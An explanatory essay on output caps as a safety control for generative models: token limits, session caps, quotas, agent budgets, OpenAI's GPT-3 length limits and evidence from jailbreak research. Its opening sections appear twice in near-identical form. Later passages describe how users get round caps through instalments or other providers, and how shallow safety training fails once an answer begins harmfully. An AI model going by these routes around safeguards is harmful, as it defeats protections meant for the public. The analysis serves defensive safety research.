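# Limits on how much a generative model may output, as a safety control

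## What is an output cap, and how could it make a model safer?

An output cap is a fixed limit on how much a generative AI model may produce, whatever the content. It may apply to the words in one answer, the exchanges in one conversation, the images an account generates in a minute, or the entire run of an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI, for example, sets a maximum answer length for each model and limits each customer's requests per minute and use per month.

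Most safety measures for these models depend on judging content. A filter has to recognise dangerous text, and a model trained to refuse has to recognise a dangerous request. Both can fail when a user words things cleverly. A cap is attractive because it only counts output, so clever wording doesn't affect it. But it treats a fraudulent medical leaflet the same as an honest one of equal length, so it can make a model safer only where harm increases with the amount of output.

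### How a limit stops an answer

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: one token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words.

A model produces one token at a time. The software around it gives it the user's prompt, receives a prediction of the next token, adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* calls this loop autoregressive generation. According to Hugging Face's *Text generation*, the loop normally ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the text, or when the number of tokens reaches a preset limit.

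The second way an answer can end is truncation, where the software cuts it off at the limit. The software counts tokens outside the model, so the limit doesn't affect how the model predicts each token. Leaving aside the randomness in how the software picks tokens, a model under a 300-token limit writes the same first 300 tokens as it would under a limit of 3,000. It doesn't wrap up early to fit the limit. An older version of Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, warned that the cut may come "perhaps midsentence or mid-word". Anthropic called the technique blunt and thought it most suitable for multiple-choice questions and short answers, where the answer comes right at the beginning. This is a drawback for safety, because truncation always keeps the opening of an answer, even when that opening is harmful.

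Software can tell a truncated reply from a finished one because the model's provider labels them differently. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a sample request asks for an explanation of quantum physics with a limit of ten tokens, or seven or eight words, and the reply is labeled as truncated. Anthropic's customers see truncation as a nuisance, and they can fix it with ordinary tools. Anthropic suggests raising the limit or sending another request for the rest, and it supplies a short program that automatically requests the continuation and joins the pieces.

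Many newer models generate intermediate steps before the final answer, a technique to which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains in capability. The tokens in these steps are called reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem, and they count toward the same limit as the visible answer. In one sample record there, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens, which left 162, or about 120 words, for the visible answer. If a model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for a response with no visible text.

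OpenAI therefore recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start to experiment with such models. For a safety cap, this means that a single token limit is no longer much use for predicting how long an answer the user can get. With a limit of 500 tokens, the model may return nothing on a hard question. A limit of 25,000 leaves room for the reasoning, but on an easy question, where the model reasons little, it would allow a visible answer of nearly 19,000 words.

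An output cap is a hard limit on length that applies whatever the prompt contains. Developers who only want shorter answers can instead change what the model writes. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* suggests asking for brevity in the prompt, including a few short examples for the model to imitate, or fine-tuning, which is further training on short responses. OpenAI also offers a "verbosity" setting, and its help page on response length explains that the setting affects the level of detail and imposes no hard limit. These methods let the model finish a brief answer, whereas a cap can cut an answer off before it is complete. But a user can try to override the model's preference for brevity by asking for 3,000 words, and a cap would still limit the response.

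Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit. The developer states how many tokens a whole task may use, and the model sees a running countdown so that it can finish the task properly as the budget runs down. The model may exceed the budget to complete an action that would be awkward to interrupt, but a separate hard limit still applies to each request.

### The four scopes

A per-response cap limits the number of tokens in a single answer. In one example on OpenAI's help page, a developer asks for a summary of about 80 words and sets the cap at 120 tokens. By the rule of thumb, 80 words need about 107 tokens, so the cap leaves a little room and cuts off the summary only if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

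A session cap limits the number of turns, or the time, in one conversation. In 2023, Microsoft limited the chat feature of its Bing search engine to five turns per session, and announced the cap in *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn is one question from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. At the same time, it set a limit of 50 turns per day, which belongs to the next scope because it applied across all of a user's conversations.

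A quota limits what one account may generate in a period. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists quotas in requests, tokens and images, by the minute or the day, and whichever runs out first takes effect. A customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute can therefore reach the limit by sending 20 requests of 100 tokens each. OpenAI applies these quotas to organisations and projects, not to individuals. A company whose app serves thousands of users has a single allowance for all of them, and OpenAI advises such companies to set their own limits for each user.

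The widest caps cover an agent's whole run on one task, across all its requests. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains one that Anthropic enforces. The developer sets a maximum cost for a session, the platform adds up the cost of the tokens as the agent works, and the session pauses when the total reaches the maximum. Other caps of this kind count tokens directly, and two budgets of the same size can allow quite different amounts of work if they count differently. In an example from Anthropic, an agent audits a program for security flaws in three requests. The agent generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of results from its tools, so Anthropic counts 19,000 against the budget. But the developer's software resends the whole history with every request, so a count of everything sent and generated would come to nearly 36,000.

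### Why developers set caps

The most common reason to cap output is cost. Customers pay by the token, and Avilla points out that an agent running unattended has no natural point at which to stop spending; it may retry a faulty test all night. Another reason is speed, because generation is usually the slowest step in using a model. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that halving the output tokens may cut the wait by about half. Its help page on response length lists cost, speed and relevance (avoiding wordy answers) as reasons, but not safety.

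Quotas have a more mixed purpose. OpenAI says it uses them to protect against abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its machines. The abuse it describes is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, which threatens availability more than the public. OpenAI also recommends limits on individual users as a defence against automated, high-volume misuse, a purpose closer to safety in the ordinary sense.

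Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists a limit on the number of turns in a chat among its measures against harm, explaining that very long chats could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or not in line with the intended tone. The clearest case of a cap set for safety is OpenAI's maximum length for text from GPT-3, which it set out of concern about long misleading articles. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still advises developers that limiting output tokens helps reduce misuse.

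A cap can have unintended effects. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes that limits meant to curb spam and misleading content also helped customers control their expenses. Presumably a limit set to save money also sometimes stops something harmful, but I would not rely on this much.

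## What is an output cap, and how could it make a model safer?

An output cap is a fixed limit on how much a generative AI model may produce, regardless of content. It may apply to the words in one answer, the exchanges in one conversation, the images an account generates in a minute, or the whole run of an agent, an AI system that works through a multi-step task with little supervision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies several caps at once. Each model has a maximum answer length, and each customer has a per-minute limit on requests and a further monthly limit.

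Most safety measures for generative models depend on judging content. A filter has to detect dangerous text, and a model trained to refuse has to detect a dangerous request. Both can fail when a user words things cleverly. An output cap limits only the amount of text or other material a model produces, so clever wording doesn't affect it. But a cap also treats a fraudulent medical leaflet the same as an honest one of equal length, so it can make a model safer only where harm increases with the amount of output.

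### How a limit stops an answer

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English text and 100 tokens are about 75 words.

A model produces one token at a time. The software around it supplies the user's prompt, receives a prediction of the next token, adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Hugging Face's guide *Generation with LLMs* calls this loop autoregressive generation. According to Hugging Face's *Text generation*, the loop normally ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the text, or when the number of tokens reaches a limit set beforehand.

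If the model reaches the limit before it finishes, its answer is truncated. The counter is in the loop that generates the tokens, outside the model, so the limit doesn't affect how the model predicts each token, and the model doesn't shorten its answer to fit. Leaving aside the randomness in how the software picks tokens, a model with a 300-token limit writes the same first 300 tokens as it would with a 3,000-token limit. An older version of Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, warned that the cut may come "perhaps midsentence or mid-word". Anthropic called the technique blunt and thought it most suitable for multiple-choice questions and short answers, where the answer comes right at the beginning. Truncation is awkward as a safety control because it always leaves the opening of an answer, even when that opening is harmful.

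Software can distinguish a truncated answer from a finished one because the provider labels them. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a sample request for an explanation of quantum physics sets a limit of ten tokens (seven or eight words), and the program then checks the reply for the truncation label. Anthropic suggests that developers either raise the limit or send another request for the rest. It also supplies a short program that requests the continuation automatically and joins the pieces. For Anthropic's customers, truncation is a nuisance that they can fix with ordinary tools.

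Many newer models generate intermediate steps before the final answer, a technique to which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains in capability. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, these steps can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. These reasoning tokens count toward the same limit as the visible answer. In one of OpenAI's sample records, a model generated 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving 162 tokens, or about 120 words, for the visible answer. The model can also reach the limit while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for a response with no visible text.

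OpenAI therefore recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start to experiment with such models. This complicates the use of a cap for safety, because a single number no longer fixes how long an answer the user can get. With a limit of 500 tokens, the model may return nothing on a hard question. A limit of 25,000 leaves room for the reasoning, but it would also allow a visible answer of nearly 19,000 words on an easy question, where the model reasons little.

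Developers who only want shorter answers have other options. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* suggests asking for brevity in the prompt, giving the model a few short examples to imitate, or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on short responses. OpenAI also offers a "verbosity" setting, which, according to its help page on response length, affects the level of detail and imposes no hard limit. These methods change what the model writes so that it finishes sooner, while a hard limit can cut an answer off partway. But a user can try to override a preference for brevity by asking for 3,000 words. The term "output cap" covers only hard limits, which apply whatever the prompt contains.

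Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit. The developer sets the number of tokens for a whole task, and the model sees a running countdown so that it can wrap up its work as the budget runs down. The model may exceed the budget if it is in the middle of an action that would be awkward to interrupt, but a separate hard limit still applies to each request.

### The four scopes

A per-response cap limits the tokens in a single answer. In one example on OpenAI's help page, a developer asks for a summary of about 80 words and sets the cap at 120 tokens. By the rule of thumb, 80 words need about 107 tokens, so the cap leaves a little room and cuts the summary off only if the model exceeds the requested length by more than that.

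A session cap limits the number of turns, or the time, in one conversation. In 2023, Microsoft limited the chat feature of its Bing search engine to five turns per session, a change it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn is one question from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the earlier conversation was cleared. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

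A quota limits what one account may generate in a period, across all its conversations. Microsoft added a quota of 50 turns a day to the Bing chat at the same time. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists quotas in requests, tokens and images, by the minute or the day, and whichever runs out first takes effect. A customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute reaches the limit after 20 requests, even if each uses only 100 tokens. OpenAI applies these quotas to organisations and projects, not individual people, so a company whose app serves thousands of users has a single allowance for all of them. OpenAI advises developers to set their own limits for each user.

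The widest scope for a cap is an agent's whole run on one task, across all the requests involved. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains one such cap that Anthropic enforces. The developer sets a maximum cost in money for a session, the platform adds up the cost of the tokens as the agent works, and the session pauses when the total reaches the maximum. A cap can also be a token budget, which is a total number of tokens for the task. Two token budgets of the same size can allow quite different amounts of work, depending on how the tokens are counted. In Anthropic's example, an agent audits a program for security flaws in three requests. The agent generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of results from its tools, so Anthropic counts 19,000 against the budget. But the developer's software sends the whole history again with every request, so a count of everything sent and generated would come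 to nearly 36,000.

### Why developers set caps

Most caps in use are meant to save money or time and have little to do with safety. Customers pay by the token, and Avilla points out that an agent running unattended has no natural point at which to stop spending; it may retry a faulty test until morning. Caps also save time because generation is almost always the slowest step in using a model. OpenAI's heuristic is that halving the output tokens may roughly halve the wait. OpenAI's help page on response length gives both reasons for a limit and adds relevance, meaning fewer wordy answers.

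Quotas have a more mixed purpose. OpenAI's first reason for them is to prevent abuse, but the abuse it describes is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, which threatens availability more than it threatens the public. Its other reasons are fair access and managing the load on its machines. OpenAI also recommends limits on individual users to defend against automated, high-volume misuse, a purpose closer to safety in the ordinary sense.

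Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists a limit on turns per chat among the company's measures against harm, because very long chats could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or out of keeping with the intended tone. The clearest case of a cap set for safety is the maximum length that OpenAI placed on text from its early model GPT-3, out of concern about long misleading articles. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still advises developers that limiting output tokens helps reduce misuse.

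A cap set for one purpose can also serve another. OpenAI reports in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that limits meant to curb spam and misleading content also helped customers control their expenses. Presumably a limit set to save money also sometimes stops something harmful. Relying on this would be unwise, because the customer usually controls a cap set for cost. The developer chooses the token limit in each request, and Avilla's spending cap comes with a command to raise or remove it. Someone who means harm and writes their own software will set a high limit. To restrain such a person, the provider has to set a cap that the customer cannot change.

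### Three ways harm can depend on quantity

Some outputs can do harm in about 20 tokens, such as a stranger's home address, a slur or a false statement that a medicine is safe. A per-response cap low enough to block these would also block nearly everything else the model does. A session cap is no better, since the harmful output may come in the first turn. A quota can reduce how often such outputs occur, but it can't prevent the first one.

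Other harm appears only past a certain length. A long set of technical instructions may be worthless without its last third, and an incomplete malicious program may not run at all. Caps are most promising against this kind of harm, provided they limit whatever has to be long for the harm to occur. A per-response cap applies to a document that has to arrive in one piece, a session cap to behaviour that worsens over a long chat, and a token budget to an attack that an agent needs many steps to carry out. Each cap has to be set below the length at which the harm begins, and a per-response cap does not really meet that condition if a user can obtain the same document in ten instalments.

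Another kind of harm grows with total volume. The misuse of GPT-3 that OpenAI found included spam promoting dubious medical products. Each message does little damage, but a hundred thousand of them do a lot. Per-response caps barely help because the messages are short. A quota on total output is better suited to this harm, and it doesn't have to keep output below a particular threshold to work. If it halves the number of messages, it removes about half the harm.

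Real cases often combine these. A romance fraud takes a long conversation with each of many victims, so a session cap and a quota could each limit it.

### Selectivity

A cap's value depends on its selectivity, which is the share of harmful output it prevents divided by the share of useful output it prevents. Stopping harmful output is not enough, since switching the model off would stop more. Suppose that a model without a cap would give 100 harmful answers and 1,000 useful ones, and that 40 of the harmful answers and 200 of the useful ones run past 500 tokens. A cap at 500 tokens would stop 40% of the harmful answers and 20% of the useful ones, giving a selectivity of 2.

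With some further invented lengths, the same answers give these results for a looser and a tighter cap:

| Cap, in tokens | Harmful answers stopped (of 100) | Useful answers stopped (of 1,000) | Selectivity | Useful answers lost per harmful answer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| 500 | 40 | 200 | 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 70 | 800 | 0.9 | 11 |

Deleting answers at random would give a selectivity of 1. The 50-token cap does slightly worse, because more of the harmful answers in this example are very short. The 2,000-token cap has the highest selectivity but lets through 85 of the 100 harmful answers, so high selectivity is not enough by itself. The mix of useful and harmful answers also matters. If the model gave 10,000 useful answers for every 100 harmful ones, with the same spread of lengths, each cap's selectivity would not change, but the 500-token cap would block 50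 useful answers for each harmful one.

The arithmetic rests on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that a truncated answer does neither harm nor good, although half a harmful text may still do some damage and half a useful one may still help. The second is that every user gives up when the answer is cut off instead of asking for the rest. The third is that all harmful answers matter equally, although a developer might gladly lose a thousand essays to prevent one catastrophe.

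The same test applies to every cap below, but the unit changes. For a session cap, the test compares harmful conversations with useful ones. For a token budget, it compares an agent's harmful tasks with its useful ones. For a quota, it compares how much the quota restricts a spammer with how much it restricts an honest customer with a lot of work.

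## Did OpenAI's length limits on GPT-3 reduce misuse?

OpenAI's length limits on GPT-3 probably did not reduce misuse by much, but OpenAI has published little evidence. The company ran a pilot study of longer text with a few customers and reported in March 2022 that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. Its account of the result is a single sentence in a footnote, and no other developer seems to have published a comparable trial.

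### The rules in 2021

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 through an API, which let their programs send text to the model and receive a reply. Developers had to pass a review before they could offer an application to the public. In its 2020 description of this review, OpenAI gave particular weight to how open-ended the application was. It considered tools especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text about anything with little effort. Limits on length were one way to make such tools safer, along with content filters, limits on topic and human checks on the output.

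The figures for these limits come from developers quoting OpenAI's rules to each other in *Content Completer requirements library*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One developer gives the maximum output for a "content completer" as 30 tokens, which is 22 or 23 words. Another quotes a ban on tools that let users generate more than about two sentences, also given as 30 tokens, on a topic of their choosing. The ban expressly covered any feature that wrote a paragraph on a topic the user chose. The rule presumably dates from between March 2021, when OpenAI added detailed requirements to its "use case guidelines", and that November, when it renamed the document.

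GPT-3 could write much more than 30 tokens, but OpenAI made the limit a condition of approval, and developers had to enforce it in their own applications. When Dancing_Monkey (2021), a user of one GPT-3 writing tool, asked for whole blog posts, a member of the tool's founding team replied that OpenAI's terms prohibited them and that the tool's prompts were all "locked on length".

Developers also discussed a 150-token limit on input, which is easy to confuse with the output cap. According to the guideline that a developer quotes in *Confused with the use case guideline*, OpenAI sometimes approved summarizers that accepted at most a paragraph (150 tokens) and ran its content filter. The developer asked whether the limit applied to each request or to everything a user submitted, and concluded that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable. In *How to get 600 characters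 limit like in copy.ai*, another developer complains that a rival writing tool, Copy.ai, accepted 600 characters of input. At four characters per token, this is 150 tokens, so Copy.ai's users may have been just within the limit.

OpenAI initially expected people to misuse GPT-3 by generating long misleading articles. This concern came from past influence operations, which are organised and usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion, where people had written such articles by hand.

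OpenAI restricted short text by type. In the February 2021 entry of the change log in its *Usage policies* (2025), the company clarified that it did not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Developers in *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* likewise understood that text ready to paste into social media was prohibited. A 30-token cap would have done little to stop tweets, since many are no longer than that.

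### Exceptions for some companies

The two-sentence limit did not apply to every company. Conversion.ai sold a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3 "with other additions". Its chief executive, Dave Rogenmoser, announced in *Jarvis by Conversion.ai* that the assistant could produce blog posts and even books.

Other developers noticed that some products exceeded the limit. The developer who started the *Content Completer* thread watched a demonstration of Conversion.ai and estimated that each click produced about a paragraph, some 70 tokens over the limit. Another typed a random idea into a similar product and got 147 tokens, nearly five times the permitted amount. The first developer was willing to believe that OpenAI had checked Conversion.ai carefully, but asked whether a newcomer with equally good safeguards could get the same exception and, if not, whether OpenAI was helping to create monopolies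 for the companies that had arrived first.

OpenAI replied in the thread that other factors sometimes counted in an application's favour, such as approval under older rules or a partnership to help OpenAI develop its guidelines. It added that many applications used other models for some features, and its rules did not cover those. In *Length of outputs*, a developer makes the same point about Copy.ai, saying that several providers were less restrictive than OpenAI and that some writing companies used them alongside GPT-3.

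Some applications had permission to exceed the cap, and a person who wanted long misleading text could look for a tool that ran on another company's model. Both gaps would have weakened any effect the cap had on misuse overall, even if it worked perfectly wherever it applied.

### The pilot

According to its March 2022 post, OpenAI then worked with a small number of customers to explore when it could safely allow long-form generation. It reports in a footnote that output restrictions had "little effect on policy violations", and that it had come to believe short content could be the greater risk when it amplifies misleading material or increases engagement with it.

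The finding is plausible given the misuse OpenAI was catching. By then it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and the examples it gave were medical spam and roleplaying racist fantasies. Spam is often short, and a racist fantasy usually breaks the rules in its first sentence, so a cap only shortens the violation.

Longer outputs might also have been expected to break the rules more often, because a longer text has more places in which to go wrong. Suppose that every stretch of 30 tokens had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules. A 30-token output would then break them 1% of the time and a 300-token output 9.6% of the time. If OpenAI saw nothing like this, violations probably depended much more on what people asked for than on how much text they received. That would weaken the case for a cap on an open writing tool, because someone who asks for hateful text will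 get some of it at any length.

The cap barred a whole category of product, tools that write a paragraph on request. If it prevented almost no violations, its selectivity was close to zero, which is worse than deleting answers at random.

### How far to trust the result

OpenAI did not publish the number of customers or outputs in the pilot, the rate of violations with and without the limits, or how it made the comparison. It may have compared the same customers before and after lifting the limits, or it may have compared the pilot customers with everyone else. The second comparison would be much weaker evidence, because OpenAI had chosen the pilot customers.

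The choice matters because these customers were probably safer than average. In its guidelines at the time, OpenAI said it wanted to work with a handful of developers on higher-risk uses, particularly people with established expertise in their fields. If the pilot drew on this group, it tested the cap on the customers least likely to commit the violations it was meant to prevent.

The small number of customers is also a problem. OpenAI (2021) reported that tens of thousands of developers were using its API, and the company had caught hundreds of bad actors by the following March. If, very roughly, one customer in a hundred was a bad actor, a pilot with 20 randomly chosen customers would have had an 82% chance of including no bad actors. The real pilot may have been larger, and some of the bad actors were presumably users of a customer's application rather than customers themselves, but a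 null result from a few accounts is weak evidence about rare misuse.

OpenAI reported on policy violations rather than harm. If it counted each offending output once, a hateful line and a hateful essay would have counted the same. A cap that cut every essay to a line would then have removed most of the hateful text without changing the total. Shortening a long misleading article may also make it less persuasive, which is the benefit OpenAI had hoped for, but this count could miss it.

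The count also depended on how well OpenAI could detect violations, which it did not do very well in those years. Steven Adler, a co-author of the 2022 post, joined the company in December 2020 to manage its product safety processes. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he recalled that the early content filter, whose thresholds he adjusted and whose replacements he later worked on, was "really, really inaccurate". By 2022 OpenAI had built classifiers for categories such as erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. Its examples did not include deception, which its rules prohibited and which was the reason for the length limits. Deception is much harder to detect automatically, since a false article about an election can look just like a true one. OpenAI has not explained whether the pilot relied on classifiers, human reviewers or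 both. If it relied mainly on classifiers like these, it may have been a poor test of whether long text is more misleading, even if it was a reasonable test of whether such text is more hateful.

Unlike the rest of the footnote, the claim about short content can't be based on the pilot, which covered long text. OpenAI presents it as something it had come to believe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides some outside support. It reported that GPT-3 could produce posts in the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory and, with a human's help on the prompts, divisive messages aimed at particular groups. The model's extreme headlines were also more consistent than its neutral ones. However, these tests didn't measure how many people the model would have persuaded.

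Finally, GPT-3 was too weak to do much of the harm that a length limit might work best against, such as writing a complete malicious program. In SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022), Miles Brundage, the post's lead author, said that OpenAI had investigated whether Codex, its model for writing code, could generate malware, and that it didn't seem to be a huge deal at that level of capability. He expected this to need watching as models improved. We therefore can't tell from the pilot whether a cap would hinder someone who wants a long and technically demanding output from a much stronger model.

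I would read the evidence differently overall if OpenAI had found a large effect, because selection and poor detection would make such an effect harder to see.

 As it is, the footnote is a modest reason to doubt caps on general writing tools.

### The rules loosen

OpenAI had begun to relax its restrictions before the footnote appeared. On 19 January 2022, according to the change log in its usage policies, it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and for writing and editing articles. *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, an undated forum thread, probably quotes the new version. In it, OpenAI called writing assistance one of the most powerful uses of GPT-3 and encouraged developers to build tools for articles, subject to some restrictions. It still disapproved of tools that wrote a significant portion of a video script. The developer who started the thread found this odd because they saw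 a script as more or less an article. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, allowed script writing as long as a human was involved.

In June 2022 OpenAI reorganised the rules by category of application, each with its own requirements. In October it stopped making developers wait for approval, moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach, and updated its safety guidance. In November it dropped the requirement to register applications. It now relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations after they happened, whereas it had previously inspected applications' designs in advance.

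The log entries don't confirm that the length limits had failed. They are a line or two each, with no mention of length or of the pilot, and OpenAI had other reasons to loosen its rules. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that better tools allowed the company to be more precise about what it prohibited. He also described pressure from competitors. When another developer allowed a use without some guardrail, OpenAI took that into account, reasoning that allowing it too would add little harm. A company under that pressure might well drop a safeguard even if it worked.

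OpenAI did not entirely give up on limiting quantity. In August 2022, Brundage gave SuperDataScience two examples of how a provider could enforce its rules: rate limits that stop people from generating text much faster than a human could process it, and an approval step before a customer's quota rises from, say, one million tokens a month to ten million. Both limit total output rather than the length of each answer. Not counting prompts, a customer with a million tokens a month could generate about 33,000 messages of 30 tokens each without breaking the old length limit.

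Neither OpenAI nor the post's authors seem to have published any figures from the pilot since.

### Advice for narrower applications

OpenAI still advises developers to reduce misuse by limiting output tokens, though it cites no evidence. This advice appears to contradict the footnote.

The pilot and OpenAI's current advice don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different kinds of application. The pilot was about long-form writing, where people have legitimate reasons to want text of almost any length. The current advice is one of several suggestions for narrowing what an application can do. For example, OpenAI also recommends that developers let users pick from a list where possible instead of typing freely, and answer support questions with existing help articles instead of new text. In 2020, it drew much the same distinction between open-ended and constrained applications.

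A shop's assistant that answers questions about deliveries might fit nearly all of its proper answers within 100 tokens. A cap of 150 tokens might cut off 1% of those answers but 30% of the improper ones, such as essays and long scam emails that people try to get from it for free. That would be a selectivity of 30. In a general writing tool, the same cap might cut off 60% of proper and improper outputs alike, for a selectivity of 1. These figures are invented, but the cap is more selective for the shop because useful work has a known length in a narrow application and not in a general writing tool. The shop's customers also can't raise the cap, because the developer sets it.

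Even here the benefit is limited. The assistant could still produce a 20-token insult, and someone who wants a long scam email can try a general chatbot instead. Restricting the assistant to questions about deliveries would probably prevent more misuse than the cap. But the cap has almost no downside for the shop, so it's worth having even if it prevents only a little misuse.

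## How much harm can a short answer do?

A short answer can do serious harm, so a cap on the length of each response protects mainly against people who need a long one. OpenAI's GPT-3 pilot seems to be the only published trial of such a cap. Most of the evidence so far therefore comes from research on other questions, such as how to score jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and what makes a message persuasive.

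### Which harms need length

These are rough estimates:

| Harmful output | Length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Threat or slur | 5 to 30 |
| Address, password or other decisive fact | 5 to 30 |
| False claim or rumour | 10 to 50 |
| Scam email | 100 to 300 |
| Misleading article of 800 words | about 1,100 |
| Small working program | several hundred to several thousand |
| Full technical procedure, with quantities and troubleshooting | several thousand |

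A cap of 300 tokens would allow the scam email and anything shorter. A cap of 30, which OpenAI once set for GPT-3 writing tools, would stop the email too.

The estimates assume that the user starts with nothing. A cap restrains novices more than experts, because a programmer whose malicious program has one fault may need only one corrected line, and a trained chemist may need only one number.

A cap on output can be useful against novices, who are a large part of the concern and need more text than other misusers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI would significantly help a non-expert with a complex weapons process only if it gave accurate, highly detailed answers to the vast majority of their questions. The cap protects against novices only if they can't collect the same text over several requests.

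### Why length changes the results of safety tests

Token limits affect how safe a model looks in testing. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench* to compare methods of attacking language models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that draw the harmful behaviour from the model. Earlier researchers had let models generate different numbers of tokens, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

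This figure is probably an artefact of the scoring rather than evidence for caps. It comes from substring matching, in which a program searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Suppose a model opens with general remarks and then declines to help. If the answer is cut off at 20 tokens, the program finds no refusal and records a success, but at 200 tokens it finds one and records a failure. The model has produced nothing harmful in either case. If this is the main cause, a lower limit makes a model look less safe, the opposite of what a protective cap should do.

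Substring matching agreed with human judges about 70% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues replaced it with a trained classifier that checks whether the answer carries out the requested behaviour. The classifier agreed with the judges 93% of the time. The team also fixed the length of answers at 512 tokens, about 380 words, so that researchers could compare results.

Even with better scoring, *HarmBench* is a poor guide to what a cap would prevent. Its rules exclude very short instances of a behaviour, so a tight cap would lower the score by definition, whether or not the short answers were harmful. They also count code with errors as a success if the model clearly tried to write it, so a malicious program that a cap had cut in half could still count even though it wouldn't run. Both rules make sense for the benchmark's purpose of testing whether a model's safeguards fail.

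Newer evaluations grade the detail in an answer. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question and turned its answers into a list of key points. A second model then scored each jailbroken answer against the list, and a jailbreak counted as successful if its answer earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. However, some of the people Anthropic paid to attack the system submitted very long outputs that gained points through volume, and Sharma and colleagues believe many of these were much less useful than their scores suggested.

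Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept the half-the-detail standard. A cap would lower scores on such a test by removing both dangerous detail and padding, and researchers couldn't tell from the score how much of the drop came from each. To evaluate a cap properly, they would have to check whether someone could still complete the harmful task with the truncated answer.

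### Safety training acts at the start of an answer

A cap cuts off the end of an answer, but safety training mostly affects the beginning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained version of Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's openings were just as predictable.

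The researchers then made the versions without safety training start each answer with a refusal phrase. Without the phrase, Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. With a refusal phrase at the start, both models looked nearly as safe as the versions with safety training.

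Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and untrained versions' predictions at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so the training gives little protection once an answer has started harmfully. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening tokens, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

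A cap can't make a model more likely to refuse. Cutting a refusal short doesn't spoil it either. Qi and colleagues print part of a 325-token refusal, and its first sentence is the one that matters. The cap makes a difference only once the model has started to comply. It could then be a real backstop, because a model with such shallow training has little tendency to stop by itself. How much harm the cap prevents depends on what the model writes first. Many sets of instructions open with a general introduction, and a 30-token cap might cut off everything after it, but a user can ask the model to leave the introduction out.

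Better training could limit the rest of the answer more selectively than an output cap. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens.

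There is also some evidence that content-based safeguards can recognise harm more easily as an answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harm grow clearer deeper into a harmful answer, although the researchers had to insert a special marker into the text to read these signals well.

### How much information fits in a short answer

The length of an answer limits how much information it can convey. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *V*^*c* different answers of *c* tokens, so one such answer conveys at most *c* × log₂(*V*) bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log₂(*V*) is about 16.6, so a 30-token answer conveys at most about 500 bits, compared with at most 3 bits for a choice among eight prepared answers.

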